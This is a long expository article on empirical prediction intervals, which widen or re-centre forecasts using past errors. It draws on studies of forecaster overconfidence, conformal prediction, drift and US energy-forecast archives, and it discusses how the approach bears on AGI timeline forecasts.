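# Empirical prediction intervals: widening forecasts by their past errors, and the effect on AGI timelines

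## Stated uncertainty and past forecast errors

An empirical prediction interval is a range for a future value whose width is based on the errors of earlier forecasts. More commonly, the width is based on the forecaster's own estimate of uncertainty, or on one produced by the forecaster's model. Williams and Goodman set out the empirical method in 1971 for business data, and economic forecasters and planners of large projects have since used it or similar methods. It is harder to apply to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, roughly human range of abilities. If people who forecast AGI are as overconfident as other forecasters, their ranges of dates should be wider. It is less clear how widening the ranges would affect the probability that AGI comes early, which might rise on its own or only alongside the probability that AGI comes very late.

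### Terms

A point forecast is a single number for a future quantity, such as a sales manager's forecast of next month's demand. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses this example to show why one number is rarely enough. Ordering too much stock adds storage costs and ordering too little loses sales, so the manager needs some idea of how far off the forecast may be. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. Its error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the error is positive when the outcome is higher. For waiting times and quantities that grow by multiplication, the ratio of outcome to forecast is often more useful than the difference.

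A stated interval gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a claimed probability, called nominal coverage, that the outcome will fall between them. Actual coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain about 80% of outcomes is calibrated, and one whose 80% intervals contain only half of them is overconfident (psychologists also say "overprecise"). A forecaster could be calibrated without being informative, by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight questions in ten and absurdly narrow ones for the other two. Users therefore also want narrow intervals, a property called sharpness, but only from a forecaster who is calibrated.

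The 10% quantile of a set of numbers is the value with a tenth of the numbers below it, and the 50% quantile is the median. An 80% interval usually runs from the 10% quantile of the forecast distribution to the 90% quantile, leaving a 10% chance of an outcome below the interval and a 10% chance of one above it.

### The recipe of 1971

Williams and Goodman's procedure measures a forecasting method's errors on a historical series. As Gardner (1988) describes it, the forecaster fits the method to the data up to an early point, forecasts what follows and records the errors. The forecaster then adds one more observation, refits and forecasts again, and repeats this until the data run out. Adding the 10% and 90% quantiles of the errors to a new point forecast gives an 80% interval. The errors should be grouped by horizon, because for nearly all methods they grow as the horizon lengthens.

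The data were monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. Chatfield reports that the forecast errors were closer to a gamma distribution, which has a long tail on one side, than to the symmetrical normal curve that textbook formulas assume. Williams and Goodman took their interval limits directly from the errors, so they did not have to assume a distribution. They recommended the method for series whose generating mechanism the data do not fully reveal, and for cases in which the standard calculations are hard to carry out. Hardly anyone used the method. Gardner knew of no reported application since 1971, which he attributed to how tedious the procedure was, and Chatfield blamed the computers of the time.

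A method fitted to the later data will match them better than it could have forecast them, so intervals based on the errors from that fit are too narrow. A formula can forecast 2005 using only data up to 1995, but a person who knows what happened by 2005 can't set that knowledge aside. For human judgment, the errors therefore have to come from an archive of forecasts that people made at the time.

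### Nine errors

Suppose a forecaster's nine past errors, from lowest to highest, are −12, −7, −4, −1, +2, +5, +8, +14 and +25, and the new forecast is 100. Adding the lowest and highest errors to the new forecast gives a range of 88 to 125.

This is an 80% interval, even though all nine past errors lie inside it. Nine errors divide the number line into ten gaps, counting the two open-ended ones. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the next error is equally likely to fall in any gap. Eight of the ten gaps lie between −12 and +25, which gives the 80%.

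Suppose the forecaster had stated an 80% interval of 92 to 108, which allows for errors between −8 and +8. Six of the nine past errors fall within that range, one of them right on the edge. That is 67%, short of the stated 80%, but it is weak evidence that the interval is too narrow. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with nine independent outcomes would capture six or fewer about one time in four.

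The errors also have a median of +2, which means that outcomes have typically been slightly above the forecasts, so the centre of the new forecast should move from 100 to 102. Re-centring moves the median by the typical past error, while widening increases the spread and leaves the median where it is. Adding the raw errors to the forecast does both at once, which is convenient but makes them harder to tell apart. To widen without re-centring, the forecaster subtracts the median of 2 from each of the nine errors before adding them to the forecast. The table shows how each operation changes the interval and the chance of an outcome beyond the stated limits, assuming that the forecaster originally put 10% on each side.

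| Treatment of the forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance of less than 92 | Chance of more than 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 100 | 92 to 108 | 10% | 10% |
| Re-centred only | 102 | 94 to 110 | under 10% | over 10% |
| Widened only | 100 | 86 to 123 | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Widened and re-centred | 102 | 88 to 125 | 10–20% | 30% |

Widening leaves the chance of an outcome below 100 at one half. It raises the chance of an outcome far below 100, and here it raises the chance of one far above by about as much. Re-centring then reverses part of the increase on the low side and adds to the increase on the high side, because this forecaster's errors tended to be positive. With a median error of −2, it would have done the opposite. Large past errors are therefore a reason to put more probability on extreme values, but they justify favouring one extreme only if they tend to fall in one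 direction.

### How narrow people's intervals are

Some of the best evidence comes from company finance chiefs. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) used 40 quarterly surveys of American financial executives that Duke University ran between June 2001 and March 2011. The executives gave the return they expected on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval, but across 13,346 sets of answers the actual return fell inside it about 36% of the time.

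The executives' average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns ranged from −13.4% to +28.8%, a width of 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. The historical range is a reasonable substitute for an empirical interval here because the executives' forecasts had no detectable relation to the returns that followed. The errors of an uninformative point forecast vary about as much as the outcomes do.

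The 13,000 answers provide less evidence than 13,000 independent forecasts would, because everyone in a given quarter was forecasting the same number and the sample covers about a decade of one market. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and estimated a standard error of 7.8 percentage points for coverage, which is far too small to explain the shortfall from 80%. Even in calm stretches of the market, coverage did not exceed 60%. In turbulent quarters the executives widened their intervals, mostly on the downside, but coverage still fell to 24%. Poor arithmetic did not seem to explain the result, since executives who did badly on a compounding puzzle in one of the surveys gave intervals no narrower than the rest.

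Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, used two more years of the same survey to follow individual executives from one forecast to the next. Executives whose interval had missed the outcome gave wider intervals afterwards, but the intervals were still too narrow. The point forecasts showed no systematic bias, so this is a clear real example of forecasts that need widening but not re-centring.

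Firms' forecasts of their own sales need both a correction for bias and wider ranges. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) compared forecasts with actual sales for a panel of American firms (6,000 of them, according to the study's entry on the Social Science Prediction Platform). The forecasts were 16% too high on average, and the variance that firms stated was about half the true variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the stated ranges were about 70% as wide as they should have been. If the errors were normal and the bias had been removed, an 80% interval of that width would contain about 64% of outcomes, a much smaller shortfall than the finance chiefs'. The study also tested four remedies in randomized trials. Better use of data and stronger incentives modestly improved accuracy at the time, while training and prompts to think through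 contingencies had no measurable effect. None of the four improved firms' forecasts in later rounds.

Forecasters are not always overconfident, however. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), by Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in Liberty Street Economics, examines the probabilities that professional economists gave in a survey for US growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro divided each forecaster's squared errors by the variance the forecaster had stated, a ratio that should average one. At horizons of one to two years, the ratio was between two and four, so the intervals should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. At horizons under a year, it was below one, so the economists were too cautious. The margins of error are large, and for inflation they always include a ratio of one. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), in The Irish Times,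 describes a study of 16,559 forecasts from the same survey that found clearer overconfidence: the economists were 53% confident and right 23% of the time. Because that result pools the forecasts into a single figure, it cannot show whether the pattern reverses at short horizons.

The evidence is thus mixed on how overconfidence changes with the horizon. Del Negro found overconfidence only in the longer forecasts. The finance chiefs did better at ten years than at one, with ten-year intervals averaging 9.4 percentage points against a historical spread of 12.4. But their ten-year forecasts were of the average annual return, and averaging removes much of the variation that makes a single year hard to predict.

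Some of the shortfall may come from the way researchers ask. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, cites an experiment in which people gave 80% intervals by two methods that ought to agree. When they gave the interval as a whole, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they gave each limit as a separate judgment, the figure was 57%. The essay's explanation is that people ordinarily trade accuracy for informativeness, as when a dinner guest says he will arrive at "5:30ish" because "between 5 and 8" would be less useful. One reader objected that this excuses narrow ranges in conversation, but not when the question explicitly asks for a 90% interval. The experiment is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for human overconfidence, but it does not eliminate the effect, since 57% is still well short of 80%, and for the finance chiefs,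 who gave each limit separately, the figure was only 36%.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments on yes-or-no questions by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found that they too were overwhelmingly overconfident. One question was how likely Russia and Ukraine were to declare a ceasefire by a certain date, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgments, a better result than Bloom and colleagues had with business owners.

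The problem with telling people to give wider ranges, as Gelman (2025) points out in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, is that someone who knows about the bias toward narrow ranges may already have widened theirs by an unknown amount. He suggests deliberately writing down a naive range and then stretching it by a fixed factor. In a 1969 experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, ranges meant to hold half of the true values held only 33% of them. On a normal curve, going from 33% to 50% coverage means going from 0.43 to 0.67 standard deviations either side of the centre, a factor of about 1.5. For quantities that must be positive, he applies the factor on a logarithmic scale. This method widens a range using other people's past errors. An interval built from a forecaster's own point-forecast errors avoids the problem of unknown earlier widening because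 it doesn't use the stated range.

### Timelines for AGI

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI first reaches a stated level of general ability. Forecasters define that level differently, so two timelines can disagree because they concern different events. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The spread comes from judgment, or from a model whose inputs someone chose by judgment, so it can be doubted for the same reason as the finance chiefs' ranges. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked his readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He told them they were probably overconfident but acknowledged that it was too early to grade their answers.

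An AGI timeline is hard to grade because the event happens at most once, and one outcome cannot show whether an 80% interval was the right width. Checking the width therefore requires errors from a reference class of past forecasts, such as predicted dates for earlier AI milestones or for other technologies, and people can reasonably dispute which cases belong in it. For dates, a convenient measure of error is the time ratio, the actual waiting time divided by the forecast one. An event expected in twenty years that came in ten has a time ratio of 0.5. If the event has not happened yet, the forecast is censored, meaning it gives only a lower limit on the ratio. Dropping such cases would bias the record toward events that came early. Time ratios that scatter widely around 1 would be a reason to widen a timeline, with more probability on both very early and very late dates. They would also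 be a reason to re-centre it on an earlier date only if their median were below 1.

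## When past errors give reliable intervals: theory and simulation

Past errors are a guide to future errors only if forecasting conditions stay much the same. Statisticians have worked out what this requires, mostly for time series, where a forecaster makes the same kind of forecast every month or year and soon learns the outcome. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, set out when the 1971 method gives the right coverage and tested the method on simulated and real series.

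### The rolling window

Suppose a forecaster has 120 monthly observations and wants an interval for next month. In Lee and Scholtes's procedure, the forecaster fits a model to months 1 to 30, forecasts month 31 and records the error. The forecaster then fits the model to months 2 to 31, forecasts month 32, and continues this way to the end of the series. This gives 90 errors, each from a month that was not used to fit the model for that forecast. For an interval ten months ahead, the forecaster uses the same windows but forecasts ten months past the end of each, which gives 81 errors.

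There are two ways to turn the errors into an interval. The normal version assumes that the errors follow a normal curve, so the 80% interval is

new forecast + mean past error ± 1.28 × standard deviation of past errors.

The mean error re-centres the interval and the standard deviation sets its width. In the quantile version, the forecaster sorts the 90 errors and adds the tenth lowest and the ninth highest to the new forecast. This works for any distribution of errors, but it needs more past errors, because a few unusual ones can greatly change the tenth lowest.

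The usual alternative is a model-based interval, whose width comes from a formula that is correct only if the model is. Suppose a series fluctuates around a fixed level and a model's forecasts are too high on average. The formula leaves out this bias, but the past errors include it, since their mean is the bias with its sign reversed. Their variance reflects the model's mistakes as well as the randomness of the series.

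### Why stationarity is enough in large samples

Lee and Scholtes prove that if a series is stationary and ergodic, the coverage of the empirical interval approaches the nominal level as the number of errors grows. Ergodic means that one long enough stretch of the series shows all of its behavior. Each error is calculated in the same way from the 30 observations in a window and the outcome being forecast. In a stationary series, the probabilities for such a stretch of data don't depend on its date, so the probabilities for the error don't either. The quantiles of the past errors then approach the true quantiles for the next error as more errors are collected.

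The argument doesn't require a good forecasting method. A poor method makes large errors, and the interval becomes wide enough to allow for them. The normal version also requires the errors to be normally distributed.

Lee and Scholtes say their result covers expert judgment. But the proof treats the forecaster as a fixed rule that turns the latest observations into a forecast, whereas people learn, change their methods and get replaced. If an expert has improved, intervals based on their old errors will be too wide. The result applies to judgment only to the extent that the forecaster's habits have stayed the same.

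The window has a fixed length for a similar reason. In the 1971 recipe the fitting sample grows at every step, so the early errors come from a less accurately fitted model than the one making the new forecast, and the errors are not stationary even if the series is. A fixed window keeps the quality of the fit constant but discards old data. Shortening the window leaves more errors for building the interval but makes the forecasts worse. With 120 observations, Lee and Scholtes found that windows of 20 to 30 worked well. Yang, Tang and Yau (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals for additive Holt–Winters methods under misspecification*, later proved a similar large-sample result for a class of methods that includes Holt–Winters smoothing, which forecasters often use for series with trends and seasons.

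The promised coverage is an average over time. If a market is calm half the time and turbulent the other half, an 80% interval based on errors from both periods might hold 95% of outcomes in calm months and 65% in turbulent ones. The average is 80%, but someone forecasting in a plainly turbulent month should expect less. Lee and Scholtes regard this as the method's main limitation. A model that tracks the series' current volatility can give a better interval for the present month, but only if the model is right. The empirical method is attractive because it does not need that assumption.

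### Simulations with the wrong model

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true process and can choose how wrong the model is. Lee and Scholtes generated series of 120 observations, built 80% intervals using a window of 30, and checked each interval against 1,000 simulated outcomes. The table gives average coverage over 1,000 runs for some of their cases. A mean-reverting series tends to return to a fixed level, while a random walk moves up or down from its last value and has no such level.

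| Series and forecasting model | Steps ahead | Model-based | Empirical, normal version | Empirical, quantile version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, normal errors | 1 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Correct model, normal errors | 10 | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct model, skewed errors | 1 | 89% | 87% | 78% |
| Deliberately biased model | 1 | 59% | 79% | 78% |
| Deliberately biased model | 10 | 69% | 75% | 74% |
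| Random walk, mean-reverting model | 10 | 67% | 73% | 71% |
| Mean-reverting series, random-walk model | 10 | 92% | 77% | 76% |

The empirical method helps most when the model is biased. Lee and Scholtes added a constant to every forecast, equal to one standard deviation of the series' random noise, and the coverage of the model-based intervals one step ahead fell to 59%. The empirical intervals restored almost all of the lost coverage, largely by shifting their centres to correct for the bias. With skewed errors, both versions that rely on the normal curve gave intervals that were too wide, and only the quantile version kept coverage near 80%.

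In the last row, the model-based interval is much too wide because a random-walk model implies that uncertainty keeps growing with the horizon, whereas for a mean-reverting series it levels off. The past errors levelled off too, so the empirical interval was narrower. Correcting an interval by past errors can therefore narrow it as well as widen it.

Ten steps ahead, every empirical interval in the table falls short of 80% coverage. Small samples are a more likely cause than non-stationarity, because coverage was 73% for the random walk, which is not stationary, and only 74% when the series was stationary and the model was correct. The 81 errors overlap heavily, since a ten-month forecast made in March shares nine of its ten months with one made in April. The months after the first window contain only nine separate stretches of ten months, so the errors carry much less information than 81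 independent errors would.

The random walk also shows that errors can be stationary when the series is not. Its level wanders, but its monthly steps keep the same distribution, and a forecasting method that follows the level makes errors that depend only on the steps. The stability of the errors is what matters for an empirical interval, so a quantity could grow rapidly for decades and still be a good candidate for the method, provided that forecasters kept missing it by similar amounts.

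Lee and Scholtes also tried the method on nine monthly exchange rates against the dollar, adjusted for differences in inflation. Economists have long disagreed about whether such rates return to an equilibrium or follow a random walk, so a forecaster could reasonably use either model. The choice of model greatly affected the coverage of the model-based intervals but had little effect on that of the empirical ones. The empirical intervals showed no advantage in the shortest forecasts. One month ahead, using the mean-reverting model, 80% model-based intervals contained 76% to 83% of outcomes, depending on the country, and the quantile version contained 76% to 84%. Lee and Scholtes advise removing trends and seasonal patterns first and having at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead.

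### The M-competition and Chebyshev intervals

The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 real annual, quarterly and monthly series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) used the same series to check the methods' intervals. About the expected share of the observations used for fitting fell outside the intervals. For most series, horizons and methods, a much larger share of later observations did.

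Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, reports results for a subset of 111 series. He cites a study by Lusk and Belhadjali in which 95% intervals from ARMA models, a standard family of time-series models, contained only about 80% of later outcomes. Gardner's own intervals, which used a different forecasting method and the normal curve, contained 79.1%.

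Chatfield's explanations for such shortfalls include errors that aren't normal, a wrongly chosen model and a process that changes. Searching for the best-fitting model makes the shortfall worse, because the search also fits accidents of the sample. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known airline series, the errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the fitted errors, and the ratio was larger for more complicated networks. He also describes an exercise in which David Draper used data up to 1980 and ten econometric models to forecast the oil price. None of the ten intervals for 1990 contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given a chosen model, which is normally the only part analysts count. Including the other 80% would make an interval about 2.2 times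 as wide.

Gardner replaced the normal curve with Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of falling more than *k* standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/*k*². A 95% interval requires 1/*k*² to be 0.05, so *k* is about 4.47. The normal curve gives 1.96, so the Chebyshev interval is about 2.3 times as wide. The 95% Chebyshev intervals contained 95.8% of later outcomes on the 111 series and 96.4% on all 1,001 series.

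These figures make the method look more reliable than it is. If the standard deviations had been right, intervals extending 4.47 of them on either side would have held nearly every outcome. Gardner calculated them from the errors of models fitted to the same data, which made them too small, and the extra width of the Chebyshev intervals happened to compensate. He says nothing guarantees the same result on other data. If the later errors were normal, the normal intervals' 79.1% coverage would imply a true standard deviation about 1.6 times his estimate, and the Chebyshev intervals would have held 99.6% of outcomes. They held 95.8%, so very large errors were more common than a normal curve allows, or the intervals did much worse on some series than on others.

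One of the series changed direction just after the forecasts were made, and the Chebyshev interval contained all eight later observations while the normal interval contained only three. But for series with fewer than 20 observations to fit, even the wider 95% Chebyshev intervals contained only 82.7% of outcomes, compared with 57.3% for the normal intervals.

Chatfield objects that 95% intervals widened this way can become "so embarassingly wide" that they tell the user little except that the future is uncertain. He prefers 80% or 90% intervals, which depend less on the extreme tails. Gardner accepts that the Chebyshev limits are much too wide when errors are normal. A forecaster with a good archive of genuine forecast errors has little use for these limits, because they can use the archive to set the interval's width. The limits are more useful to someone who has only fitted errors and expects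 those errors to be too small.

### Conformal prediction

Large-sample results are little help to a forecaster with only twenty past errors. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, gives a guarantee for any number of errors, but it has the stricter requirement that the errors be exchangeable.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the same reasoning as the earlier example with nine errors, but for any number of errors. With *n* past errors, the next error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks from smallest to largest. An interval that includes the next error whenever its rank is in the lowest 90% therefore has at least 90% coverage, whatever the shape of the error distribution and however bad the forecasts.

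The simplest version ignores the direction of the errors. The forecaster sorts their absolute sizes, takes the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and puts that distance on each side of the new forecast. If there are no ties, coverage is at least 90% and exceeds 90% by less than 1/(*n* + 1), according to *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). The interval is symmetrical even if nearly all the past errors were in one direction.

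The forecaster can let the two sides of the interval differ by keeping the signs of the errors and calibrating each tail separately. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) describes software that does this for point forecasts from any source. The method gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) to each of the *n* past errors and to an infinitely large error, because the next error might exceed all the past ones. For a 90% interval with 5% in each tail, the upper limit is the past error in position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting up from the smallest. With 18 errors that is position 19, which does not exist, so the limit is infinite. With 19 errors, position 19 is the largest error, and by the same reasoning the lower limit is the smallest error. Coverage is then 18/20, or exactly 90%.

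The same calculation gives the smallest number of past errors for other intervals.

| Interval | Equal probability in each tail | Absolute errors only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 19 | 9 |
| 95% | 39 | 19 |
| 98% | 99 | 49 |

With fewer errors than this, a finite interval has to rely on something else, such as an assumed shape for the tails. The normal version of the empirical interval relies on an assumption of this kind, and so do Chebyshev intervals, though more cautiously.

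Even with the minimum number of past errors, a forecaster can't be very sure that the interval will cover 90% of future outcomes. The 90% is an average over all the sets of errors the forecaster might have collected, and the forecaster has only one. If the errors are independent, an interval spanning 19 of them has about a one-in-twelve chance of covering less than 80% of future outcomes. With 38 errors, there is a 90% chance that the range from smallest to largest covers at least 90%. Two recent papers criticize the standard guarantee for this reason. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses synthetic data to show that actual coverage stays close to the target with 1,000 past cases but varies widely with small sets, and proposes using a more cautious quantile. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical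 Applications* (2025) points out a lesser-known guarantee that applies to the particular set a forecaster has.

Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a time series. Suppose a forecaster's errors come in runs, with several high months followed by several low ones. Even if the errors are stationary, with similar runs in every decade, they are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would break up the runs. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review and benchmark, notes that errors from a single series technically violate the condition. The exact guarantee then no longer holds, and the forecaster has to rely on large-sample results like those of Lee and Scholtes.

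### When errors drift

If the distribution of errors changes over time, old errors are less relevant. Barber and colleagues handle this by giving each past error a weight between 0 and 1, usually smaller for older errors, and by working out how much coverage the interval can lose. Their measure of change is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For independent errors, the bound is

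loss of coverage ≤ 2 × the weighted average distance between each past error's distribution and the next one's,

where the next error itself counts in the average with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0. If all past errors have equal weight and each is at a distance of 0.05, a 90% interval still covers at least 80%.

Suppose drift is steady, so that the distance grows by at most ε with each step back in time. If an error *j* steps old has a weight of ρ to the power *j*, with ρ below 1, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). A smaller ρ lowers this bound by discounting old errors faster, but it also leaves less evidence. By the counting argument above, a finite 90% interval from absolute errors requires weights that add up to at least 9, so ρ has to be above 0.9 and the bound can't go below 20ε. The lowest possible bound is therefore about 2 percentage points if ε is 0.001, and about 20 points if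 ε is 0.01, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

The method does better in practice than these worst cases suggest. In Barber and colleagues' simulation of gradual drift, standard 90% intervals covered 83.8% of outcomes, and intervals that gave recent errors more weight covered 88.8%. Giving recent data more weight in the forecasting model as well raised coverage to 90.7%, with narrower intervals than the standard ones. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, standard intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and the two weighted methods covered 89.0% and 89.3%. When the researchers shuffled the electricity data, standard coverage rose to 89.9%, which is good evidence that change over time had caused the shortfall. The shortfall was mostly in the middle of the period, when the series was noisier.

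Drift can make intervals too wide as well as too narrow. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage falls below the target if the errors are becoming more variable and rises above it if they are becoming less variable. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell which will happen. The bound depends on distances that the forecaster doesn't know. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating them impractical without knowing the distributions. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) adds that when the weights depend on the data, a forecaster cannot compute the relevant distances from a single stream. To use the bound, a forecaster therefore has to judge how fast things are changing.

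A sudden break is harder to deal with. If the distribution changed *k* steps ago and has been stable since, Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage by ρ to the power *k*. With ρ at 0.99, the value they used in their experiments, the bound is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. They say that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to past ones. In 1998, Chatfield reached much the same conclusion about sudden structural change. On this view, someone who thinks AI progress has recently entered a new regime has a reason to distrust intervals based on older errors, but not a reason to prefer narrower ones.

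### Learning from misses

Gibbs and Candès avoid having to know the rate of drift by adjusting the interval after each outcome. Their method keeps a working miss rate, which starts at 10% for a 90% interval, and changes it by the rule

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (10% − miss),

where "miss" is 100% if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0% if it fell inside, and γ is a small step size. At their chosen step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points. One miss cancels nine hits, so the working rate can stay level only if about one outcome in ten is a miss.

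This guarantees, without any assumptions about the data, that after *T* forecasts the actual miss rate differs from the 10% target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*). With a step size γ of 0.005, that bound is 181/*T*, so it takes about 3,600 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target. Increasing the step size to 0.05 reduces the number to 380, but the intervals then change more from one forecast to the next.

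The guarantee can also hold when the intervals are useless. After enough misses, the working rate falls below zero and the method gives an infinite interval, which cannot miss. In principle, a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by mixing infinite intervals with ones that are far too narrow. The evidence that the method is useful comes from real data. Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily stock volatility, and coverage over two-year stretches stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. A non-adaptive version failed badly for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, in the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the non-adaptive version had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve stocks they examined.

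The same paper also analyses how close the method comes to the target over shorter periods, but the analysis relies on strong assumptions, including that the amount of drift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says that none of these assumptions can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and gives a version of the method that doesn't need them and adjusts when the speed of drift changes.

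Forecasting many steps ahead slows the learning, because the error of a forecast made *h* periods ahead is known only *h* periods later and the correction must rely on old forecasts. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, allow for this delay and for the correlation between errors at different horizons. Under some conditions on the errors and the procedure, their method guarantees long-run coverage of at least the nominal level at each horizon, without assuming exchangeability. They also bound how far coverage can fall short over a limited number of forecasts. According to Wang and Girolimetto, the part of this bound due to the delay grows with the horizon.

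It is less clear whether the simpler 2021 rule keeps its guarantee at longer horizons. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024) claims in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* that his version keeps that guarantee at every step ahead. Wang and Girolimetto apply the rule to delayed errors and say that no long-run guarantee has been established for their version. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) goes back to assuming a stationary series, which allows it to derive bounds on how calibration depends on the horizon and on how much history the forecasting method uses.

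All these methods need a steady supply of outcomes. A forecaster who made a 20-year forecast every year would wait 20 years for the first error and 38 for the nineteenth, and each forecast would share 19 of its 20 years with the next one. The practical alternative is to use errors from a reference class of other forecasts, but these have to be exchangeable with the new one. If they aren't, the intervals can miss too often, as Barber and colleagues found with data from the 2020 American presidential election. They predicted how much the Democratic vote had changed in each county, using 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to set the width of the intervals for 1,957 counties elsewhere. The standard 90% intervals contained the actual change in only 74% of those 1,957 counties.

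## Published forecasts of energy, the economy and crop prices

Some government agencies have forecast the same quantities every year for decades. Researchers can use archives of these forecasts to build intervals from the errors known at an earlier date, then compare the intervals with what happened next. The comparison can show whether the errors kept the same spread, which widening relies on, and the same bias, which re-centring relies on. In the archives for energy and the US economy, the spread has mostly been more stable than the bias, with one large exception.

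### The Annual Energy Outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes an Annual Energy Outlook with projections of prices, production and consumption. Its main projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws and regulations stay in force. The EIA also publishes scenarios that change one or a few assumptions, such as economic growth or the world oil price, but it gives them no probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) treated the reference case as a forecast, as the EIA does when it reviews its own errors. They tested whether past errors would have given a better idea of the uncertainty than the scenarios did.

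They followed 18 quantities through the outlooks of 1982 to 2016. Seven are prices, though oil, gas and coal prices each count twice, once in nominal dollars and once adjusted for inflation. For the other quantities, they measured errors as a percentage of the outcome. Percentages work badly for prices because a forecast can be several hundred percent above the actual price but never more than 100% below it. For prices they used a logarithmic error instead:

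log error = ln(outcome) − ln(forecast).

Kaack and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign. A price that turns out to be double the forecast gives a log error of +0.69, and one that turns out to be half the forecast gives −0.69. The two errors therefore count equally, and an interval built from log errors cannot include a negative price.

These errors imply very wide intervals for some quantities. For natural gas prices seven years ahead, the log errors had a standard deviation of 0.76. If the log errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval runs from the forecast divided by about 2.7 to the forecast multiplied by about 2.7. A forecast of $5 would have an interval from about $1.90 to $13.30. Electricity sales are much easier to forecast. At the same horizon, a forecast of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours would have an interval from about 3,680 to 4,380.

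Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of putting a distribution around the reference case. The first, the 1971 recipe, uses the raw past errors. The second uses the same errors but keeps the distribution centred on the reference case. The third is also centred there, but uses a normal curve with the standard deviation of the past errors. The fourth uses a normal curve based on how much the quantity itself has changed over periods of the same length, rather than on past forecast errors. The researchers set up the methods with data from 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They left out the 2009 outlook because the EIA had updated its reference case but not its scenarios.

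### Scoring the distributions

To compare the methods, Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how close a forecast distribution is to the outcome. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the distribution, then

score = average of |X − outcome| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

and a lower score is better. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the score is just the size of the error. A wider distribution gets a larger deduction from the second term, but it also puts more probability far from the outcome, which raises the first term. A forecaster therefore can't improve the expected score by making the distribution wider than the real uncertainty.

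Kaack and colleagues scored the scenarios by giving a third of the probability each to the lowest scenario, the reference case and the highest scenario. Suppose these are 80, 100 and 120. If the outcome is 120, the reference case alone scores 20 and the three scenarios together score 11.1, where lower is better. If the outcome is 100, the reference case scores 0 and the three scenarios score 4.4. Scenarios of 98, 100 and 102 would score 19.1 for an outcome of 120, hardly better than the reference case alone. The EIA's scenarios were also too close together. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the lowest and highest scenarios, and the scenarios scored only slightly better than the reference case alone.

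The table shows how often each method had the best or second-best score, averaged over horizons of about one to eight years.

| Method | Centre of the distribution | Best | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve from past errors | Reference case | 9 | 5 |
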